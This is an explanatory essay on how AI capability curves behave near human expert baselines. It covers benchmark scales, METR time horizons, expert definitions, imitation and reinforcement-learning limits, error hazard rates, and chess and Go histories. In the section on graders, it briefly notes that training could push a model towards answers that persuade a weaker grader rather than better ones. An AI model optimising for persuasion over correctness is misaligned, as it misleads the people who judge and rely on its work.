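# How AI capability curves behave near human expert performance

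## Capability curves and the expert baseline

A capability curve plots how well AI systems do some kind of work against time, the computing power used to train them, or what they cost to run. The chart usually also has a horizontal line, the expert baseline, which marks the score that a stated group of human experts reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. AI systems have now passed this baseline on many tests, and how the curves behave near it matters to anyone using them to forecast science, employment or risk. The curves could flatten at about the performance of the people whose work the systems learned from, continue on the same trend, or steepen.

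GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. PhD-level specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever non-specialist with a search engine would still get most of them wrong. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 96.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a table of independently run tests.

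After such a crossing, the score has almost no room left to rise, and the change outside the test is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (models that work through a task on their own, with tools) completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It still describes human researchers as central to the work. OpenAI's best model beats specialists at their own exam questions, but by this estimate the company's agents still fail at more than half of these research tasks.

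### The four scales

The shape of a capability curve depends partly on its vertical axis. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so a curve drawn in percent must flatten near the top even if the systems keep improving as fast as ever. The highest achievable score is often below 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can hold scores down, and that guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. The rise from 92% to 96.3% on GPQA Diamond looks small on a chart, but it cut the share of wrong answers by more than half, from 8% to 3.7%.

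Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no upper limit. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in a match, so a 200-point lead gives an expected share of about 76% anywhere on the scale, including at expert level. But a rating only measures a system relative to the opponents it has played, so there is an expert baseline only if human experts have played in the same pool. Chatbot ratings are based on votes by people who compare two answers, so they depend on voters still being able to recognise the better one.

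A capability index tries to get round the ceiling by pooling many tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the model of Ho and colleagues:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

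On this scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, GPT-4.5 would score 10% and GPT-5 would score 50%. The table extends this calculation to later years, assuming capability rises by 0.55 a year. Its last column gives the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion in which a capability gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

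| Years after GPT-5 | Capability | Score on the imaginary benchmark | Time horizon (GPT-5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 90% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 99% | 58 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 99.9% | 440 |

This exercise holds growth fixed and is not a forecast. Although the pace is the same in every row, the percentage makes progress look stalled, while the horizon makes it look explosive.

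The index reduces ability to one number, which does not quite fit real models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. The newest benchmarks matter most for measuring models at the frontier, but Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates their difficulty because few models have done well on them yet.

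The time horizon takes human working time as its measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted for each model

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, had an h of 59 minutes; it managed an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling, gives the conversion: the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Since 15 is about a quarter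 of 59, β must be close to 1, and with β = 1 the odds of success are simply h to t. On an eight-hour task they are 59 to 480, a chance of 11%. Double the horizon and the chance rises to about 20%.

Time horizons have lengthened a great deal since then. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth still looks exponential, though weaker on work that depends on judgment.

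A horizon chart has no line for expert performance because it measures tasks by how long they take people. A system that could do any task people can do, however long, would never drop to a 50% success rate, so its horizon would be infinite. In a January note on the metric's limits, one of its creators calls this a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially (METR, 2026). If so, the horizon curve in hours steepens as systems approach human level, even though a curve of percentage scores flattens. In practice, the test tasks may run out before systems reach that point, since METR's suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours.

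Equal distances on these axes need not mean equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the difficulty of a task for AI vary freely with its human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a move from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount, as one more degree Celsius does. If he is right, and none of the four scales seems to be an exception, claims about which system is better are more reliable than claims about how fast systems improve, since a bend at the expert line may come from the axis.

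### Who counts as an expert

The human baseline is as open to question as the capability curve. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has placed human scores on the scale of Ho and colleagues, sorts them into average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of experts and top performers. Human scores vary widely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. On FrontierMath, whose problems go up to research level, the human figure of 35% is the share that teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts, 40 people in all, solved between them in four and a half hours with internet access. No single person achieved that score. "Expert level" can thus mean the median professional, a specialist in the exact field, a pooled committee or the best person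 alive, and the lab estimates that years can pass between AI reaching one of these levels and the next.

Even among specialists, the baseline varies by source. People who held PhDs in the relevant field, or were working towards them, scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond in the benchmark's original study, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. Artificial Analysis gives a figure of 65%. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an online summary of the benchmark, the set consists of questions that expert annotators got right and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way would raise the scores of the experts whose answers were used in the selection, but not those of a new group.

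On the imaginary benchmark above, raising the expert baseline from 69.7% to 81.2% would delay the crossing by between three and four months. The models' scores are also noisy. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA results at around 2–3%, so a score of 72% would not establish that a model had passed even OpenAI's experts.

Time limits, tools, pay and familiarity with the job all shift a baseline, and METR's data give some idea of how much. For the longest research-engineering tasks in METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues fixed the human time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A longer time limit would presumably have raised the pass mark. On the other long tasks, they offered the people they timed bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others, and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI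 tools. The baseline is therefore a professional working without AI, which is becoming less common. Familiarity had the largest effect. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so an hour of "human time" on such a task might be three to twelve minutes for a maintainer.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an online discussion, defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. The number in the title is absurdly large because Claude had roughly caught up with METR's human testers, whose incentives METR has acknowledged were not strong. If well-paid people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026.

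ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, similarly found that changes to the human baseline affect the length of time horizons more than their rate of growth. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failures makes horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time a horizon takes to double changed by less than 10% in every variant. This doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

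Wei and colleagues were harsher about the field as a whole in a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they argue that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support comparisons between people and AI, and they propose a checklist for better ones. This objection now matters much less for GPQA Diamond, where the AI score of 96.3% is 15 points above the highest expert figure. It still matters when AI scores are within a few points of the expert baseline, which is usually when someone announces that AI has passed it.

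### Quality and quantity

If a system has genuinely reached the expert baseline, its effect on the world depends on both how good its best work is and how much work it can do. For example, a baker's peak quality is the best cake she can make, and her throughput is the number of cakes her shop produces in a day. She can increase throughput by working faster or through parallelism, which means adding bakers and ovens so that more cakes can be made at once. Throughput determines the shop's takings on an ordinary Saturday, but in a competition only the best cake counts, and making more plain cakes doesn't help.

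Parallelism can help in the competition too, since the baker can make twenty cakes and enter the best one, if someone can tell by tasting which is best. AI researchers call whatever picks the best result a verifier, which may be a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. But more ovens do not shorten the time a single cake needs to bake. That time is a bottleneck, a part of the process that does not speed up and so limits how fast the whole process can go.

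By the time a model matches a specialist's peak quality, it usually has far higher throughput. METR notes that AI systems tend to be much faster than people on the tasks they can solve, and an operator can run many copies. Output could therefore change a great deal at the expert baseline without any further gain in quality.

METR warns that a 50% time horizon does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than that horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and when a model needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and each take more human labour to fix. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon falls from 59 minutes at 50% success to little more than one minute at 98%. The 98% figure is an extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure such high success rates with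 confidence.

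## Why progress might slow, continue or jump at expert level

### The limits of imitation

A language model first learns by imitation. It learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This suggests that progress may slow at expert level because, as the model improves, it has fewer examples of better work to copy, and none better than the work of the best experts. The capability curve should then flatten somewhere near the level of the people who wrote the text.

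Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500.

They did this by averaging many players' choices. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a copy can never beat the best of its sources, because an average is never higher than its highest member. But the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most probable option, can be lowered. Near zero, the model always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. In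 effect the players vote, and their individual mistakes cancel out. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but most of the benefit came from a few positions, with gains of more than five points in some.

The vote fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of players choose the same blunder, the model will choose it every time. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in the data that stronger players' moves vary less, and they think this explains the result. None of the three models got clearly past 1500, so their small size may also have held them back. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

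Averaging can also combine the knowledge of people who know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on data from simulated experts with different knowledge and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped the models surpass those experts. A model might therefore learn more medicine than any one doctor knows without seeing an example of superhuman medicine. But averaging should help less as the data come from more skilled people, because they make fewer mistakes to cancel out.

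Search can get past the imitation ceiling without better examples. A chess program looks several moves ahead, or further with more computing power, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the best line. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, puts the gain at 30–60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware, and there is no obvious reason for that rate to change at the level of the world champion. But gaining 300 points would take five to ten doublings, or 32 to about 1,000 times the computing power. Search also needs a reliable way to score what it finds, and scoring is much easier in chess than in most professions.

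### Graders and checkable results

After the imitation stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This no longer requires examples of better answers, but it requires a grader that can recognise them. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. This problem should get worse near the expert baseline. A junior doctor can grade a student's diagnosis, but if two diagnoses are both better than any she could make herself, she may prefer the worse one. Training would then push the model towards answers that persuade her.

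But checking is often much easier than doing. A proof checker can confirm a proof it could never have found, and a programmer can run tests on code she could not have written. When work can be checked this way, graders need not run out at expert level. Newsroom America reported that METR's latest data show weaker growth on work that depends on judgment, which is roughly what one would expect from the scarcity of graders.

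Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning on checkable results teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If a base model, which has learned only by imitation, solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises q from 1% to 50% greatly improves the single-attempt score but raises pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

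*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable. It reports that the base model's attempts already include the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this partly to problems on which every attempt fails. With no success to reward, the model learns nothing from them, although they are the ones that most call for new ideas. Training also concentrates the model on the approaches it already uses most, and some rare ones that would have worked disappear. The paper nonetheless argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems, can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

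Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of the words in a solution. They tested the small open model Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The training had raised the success rate on single attempts from 10% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's next word (or part of a word) wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

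Over 256 attempts, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the training had reduced variety somewhat. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried a method that only makes the base model favour its most probable answers, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed which choices the model made at those few points, rather than only making it more likely to pick the ones it already favoured.

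The best evidence for new ability comes from experiments in which models combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure that was new to them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made of two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

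*OMEGA* (2025) found much less. Its models mastered mathematical skills separately but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. The difference may come from what the models had learned earlier. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems from two to between three and five, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part examples. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise reports that models generalised worse when their earlier training had left out some basic skills.

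Reinforcement learning thus seems able to extend and recombine skills a model already has, but these experiments give little evidence that it can create a basic skill from scratch. Most of the experiments used small models or artificial puzzles, and the largest systems may behave differently.

A model may not need new abilities to pass the expert baseline. On most tests, people get one attempt at each question. A base model that solves 90% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts could beat experts who score 70% if training made its occasional successes reliable. The dispute over whether training adds new abilities matters more for whether a model's best work can surpass that of the best people, because training can't make a solution reliable if the model never produces it.

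### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, expects a jump. *The range of human intelligence*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, sets out his argument. He argues that people seem to differ enormously in intelligence because we mostly compare them with each other. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny, since all human brains are nearly identical. An AI system that moved along this scale at a steady pace would spend a long time below the human range and then cross it almost at once. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives the example of a system that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030. It could then match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

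The history of AI up to 2015 looks quite different. Grace points out that programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion at chess, and about two at backgammon. People also vary more than Yudkowsky suggests. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Nearly identical designs can perform very differently. For example, the fastest runners have much the same bodies as mediocre ones but cover a mile about four times as fast.

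AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations could explain this variation in human ability. Every generation brings new mutations, and if some affect the brain, many people will fall well short of what the human design allows. But random damage makes a machine worse whether or not the machine is easy to improve. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the range of human ability is weak evidence of how fast AI will move through it.

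Another problem, raised in a comment under Grace's article, is that chess champions differ from beginners in training as well as talent. The wide range of chess ability may therefore mostly reflect practice, and the range of general ability could still be narrow. Grace also gives a reason why general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. By her very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, five to ten times what chess programs gain from doubling their hardware. If general AI scaled like brains and hardware drove the progress, four decades would shrink to between four and eight years. Grace notes that one of the figures in this calculation is an estimate that its source does not justify.

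Slate Star Codex tries to reconcile the two views by supposing that people are so far above other animals that even small differences among people cover a lot of ground. On an invented scale where chimps score 20, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, a system that took five years to reach the chimps would, at the same pace, need another 20 to reach the average person and 25 more to reach Einstein. The argument depends heavily on the scale, and nobody knows how to construct a real one. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab more recently estimated that years can pass between one level of human expertise and the next, which fits neither crossing the human range in a day nor taking four decades to do it.

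### Rare errors and long tasks

Slate Star Codex also suggests that AI systems may linger in the human range because they are much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others. When the essay appeared, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and did not get lost, but they coped badly with icy roads and animals running into traffic. Their progress seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst drivers and the best, but companies have since put driverless taxis into commercial service.

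The example shows why the last errors might take the longest to fix. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 hours of driving, a car has to drive about 10,000 hours to meet it once. After engineers have fixed the common problems, the remaining ones are rarer, and each further cut in the error rate takes more data than the one before. Engineers can stage or simulate rare events, but only the ones they think of. A system at expert level has mostly rare errors left, so its progress should slow there.

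But each error that disappears is also worth more, at least on long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing the whole task is p^n. Setting p^n equal to one half and taking logarithms gives H, the number of steps the system can complete half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

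With 99% reliability per step, H is about 69. With 99.5% it is about 138, and with 99.9% about 693. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), and halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and shows that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy shrink. For task length H to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, single-step accuracy p has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. A benchmark of single steps would show progress slowing, with gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points, while task length doubled at a constant rate. If p instead rose in a straight line to 100%, H would rise to infinity as p reached 100%, even though accuracy had improved at a constant pace.

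### Half-lives and hazard rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's human time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. The agent then has a half-life, just as a radioactive atom does, and the half-life equals its 50% time horizon T:

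chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, one with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The length of task it can complete 80% of the time, its 80% horizon, should then be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, close to the ratio of 0.25 that Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. That is a lag of six doublings, or between three and four years at the seven-month doubling time of that period.

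Ord compared his curve with the success rates of six AI agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter fewer. It did not fit the success rates of people, which were about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would have reduced their success rate to 0.4% (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip).

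In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much the value of k matters for systems with the same 50% horizon.

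| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low k raises success rates on very long tasks but lowers them on short ones, where users usually want near-perfect reliability. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, or about ten doublings behind it, compared with six at k = 1. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these high-reliability horizons are very uncertain.

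Even the hazard may not really be falling. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent's average success rate will be 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall steeply, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether the hazard within tasks is constant, falling or even rising.

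Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In his model, if the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes on the shorter task are more likely than one on the longer. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard, and the hazard appeared to rise for the five strongest models in an older release of the data.

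This result is fragile. In the newer release, the sign of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that repeated runs do not share hidden causes of failure. Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so an independent check would be welcome. He proposes settling the question by running the same task at several lengths, many times each.

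### When errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues had already varied the length of a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake was one of execution. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet the accuracy of even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

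To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were just as vulnerable. They call this effect self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

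Models that had learned to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Another test measured how many numbers the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the formula gives step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference no ordinary benchmark would detect. Both models are from 2025, and sums are very different from real projects, in which an agent chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake.

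Recovering from errors can greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the rate of harmful errors per step falls to (1 − p)(1 − r), and H rises to roughly 0.69/((1 − p)(1 − r)). A system with 99% reliability per step that repairs nine errors in ten can complete about 693 steps, as many as a system with 99.9% reliability that repairs none. Ord took the constant hazard model's good fit as a hint that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, and suggested that people might perform well on long tasks because they recover better. A system has to notice an error to repair it, so the gain should be largest where it has a good verifier, such as a set of software tests.

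Some errors can't be fixed this way. If an agent misunderstands one assignment in five from the start, its success rate cannot exceed 80%, however carefully it carries out each step. Running it again will not help if it misunderstands the assignment the same way each time.

### What each argument predicts

If imitation sets the limit, models trained without reinforcement learning should level off slightly above their typical source, with the lowest plateaus in fields where experts tend to make the same mistakes. If graders are the constraint, progress should slow near the expert baseline in fields such as strategy or literary criticism, continue in mathematics and programming, and speed up again wherever someone builds a better verifier. If reinforcement learning only adds reliability, a model's success rate on single attempts should rise towards its base model's pass@256, while pass@256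 stays the same.

If rare cases hold progress back, each halving of the error rate should take more effort than the one before, and the remaining failures should be increasingly unusual. Yudkowsky's view that the range of human ability is narrow implies that AI will go from the level of the average person to that of the best almost at once, in one field after another, while Grace's evidence suggests this will take years or decades. If step reliability explains the rapid growth of time horizons, error rates on single steps should halve about as often as horizons double. If horizons lengthen while those error rates stay the same, that would suggest systems are getting better at recovering from their mistakes.

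## Games and image recognition: fields where AI has passed the human range

We can check these predictions in several fields where AI has already gone from beginner level to the top of the human range, or close to it. AI Impacts dated this crossing in four games and two kinds of image recognition: naming the objects in photographs (the ImageNet test) and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina. The record of progress after the crossing mostly stops in 2020, when AI Impacts compiled it.

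| Field | First program | Entered the human range | Reached the top | Time between | Later progress recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | 14 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | 13 years, until the game was solved |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | about 20 years | 2 years |
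| ImageNet | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | 5 years, more slowly |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 1996 (just below experts) | 2016 | 20 years | none given |

### Chess ratings below and above the champion

Chess has the best data because people and programs both have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range between 800, a typical beginner's rating, and 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record from 2014. A chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a 1957 program at about 800 but gives no source. There is better evidence for the top of the range. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranked programs by playing them against one another on ordinary computers, rated Rybka 1.2 at 2902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts' summary gives about 11 years of progress after that,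 but its data cover 14.

IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. AI Impacts does not count this as the point when AI passed the human range, because winning one short match does not establish a higher rating. Deep Blue was also a specialised machine, and the best program on the Swedish list that year was rated only 2418. Crossing the human range took four decades if Deep Blue marks the end, as Grace reported in 2015, and nine years longer if the end is when ordinary computers passed it.

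The chess rating curve hardly bends at the human champion's level. The top program on the Swedish list gained about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and 48 a year from 2006 to 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came when the Swedish association introduced a strong new program and faster test computers at the same time.

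Progress was much less regular over shorter periods. From 2002 to 2005 the top rating rose by only 49 points, to 2808, which could have looked in 2005 like a plateau just below Kasparov. It rose by only three points between 2008 and 2013, when programs were already far better than any person. The association used the same type of computer for years at a time, which may explain some of these pauses.

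The top rating on the list also rose more slowly at the end, from 3573 in 2020 to 3586 in 2023. The slowdown came about 700 points above Carlsen's record, so a shortage of human examples probably didn't cause it. It may instead reflect a limit of the rating scale. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, near-perfect programs will draw nearly all their games with each other, and their ratings will bunch together. Comparing these ratings with human ones also requires extrapolation, since the association calibrated its scale against human players in 2000.

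### Go in decades, years and days

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) infers that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The early data are informed guesses, partly by the author of a successful Go program, because early programs did not play in tournaments. She dates the top of the range to May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. A version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which implies a lead of about 363 Elo points. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless he would have won more than 89% of his games against the May version.

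Go programs made much of their progress between 2015 and 2017. A chart in Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, puts the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1900 Elo and the 2015 version of AlphaGo at about 3100. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was at about 3700, and the one that beat Ke Jie was at about 4800. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* gives Lee a rating of around 3500 and Ke Jie 3670. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, the version of October 2017, a rating of 5185.

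In about two years, the best program went from about 1,800 points below Ke Jie to 1,500 above him. At the pace of chess programs, reaching his level alone would have taken more than 30 years. More hardware during play does not explain the later gains, since the AlphaGo of 2015 ran on 176 graphics chips, while the two strongest versions each used four of Google's specialised AI chips. Grace had written in January 2015 that Go programs were improving gradually, much as chess programs had, and were getting close to superhuman level. The speed of the last part of the rise, and how far it would continue past the human range, could not have been predicted from that gradual progress.

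AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in a day and a half. It began with random moves and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used those estimates to look ahead. The resulting games trained the network, which then produced better games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the learning as smooth throughout. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that human players learn, and later preferred its own variations.

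The previous 30 years included the work of inventing methods and building faster computers, and the 36-hour training run began after that work was done. Forecasts of when AI will pass people in a field have to allow time for this research. The training curve shows only whether a working method slows down or speeds up at human level, and in Go it did neither.

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network to imitate professional players, which directly tests whether imitation levels off at expert level. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this network improved faster than the self-play network at first but levelled off after about 40 hours at around 3500 Elo, almost exactly Lee's rating. The self-play network, which learned from the results of its games, overtook it after about 20 hours and finished above 4000, although it was always worse at predicting what a human professional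 would play.

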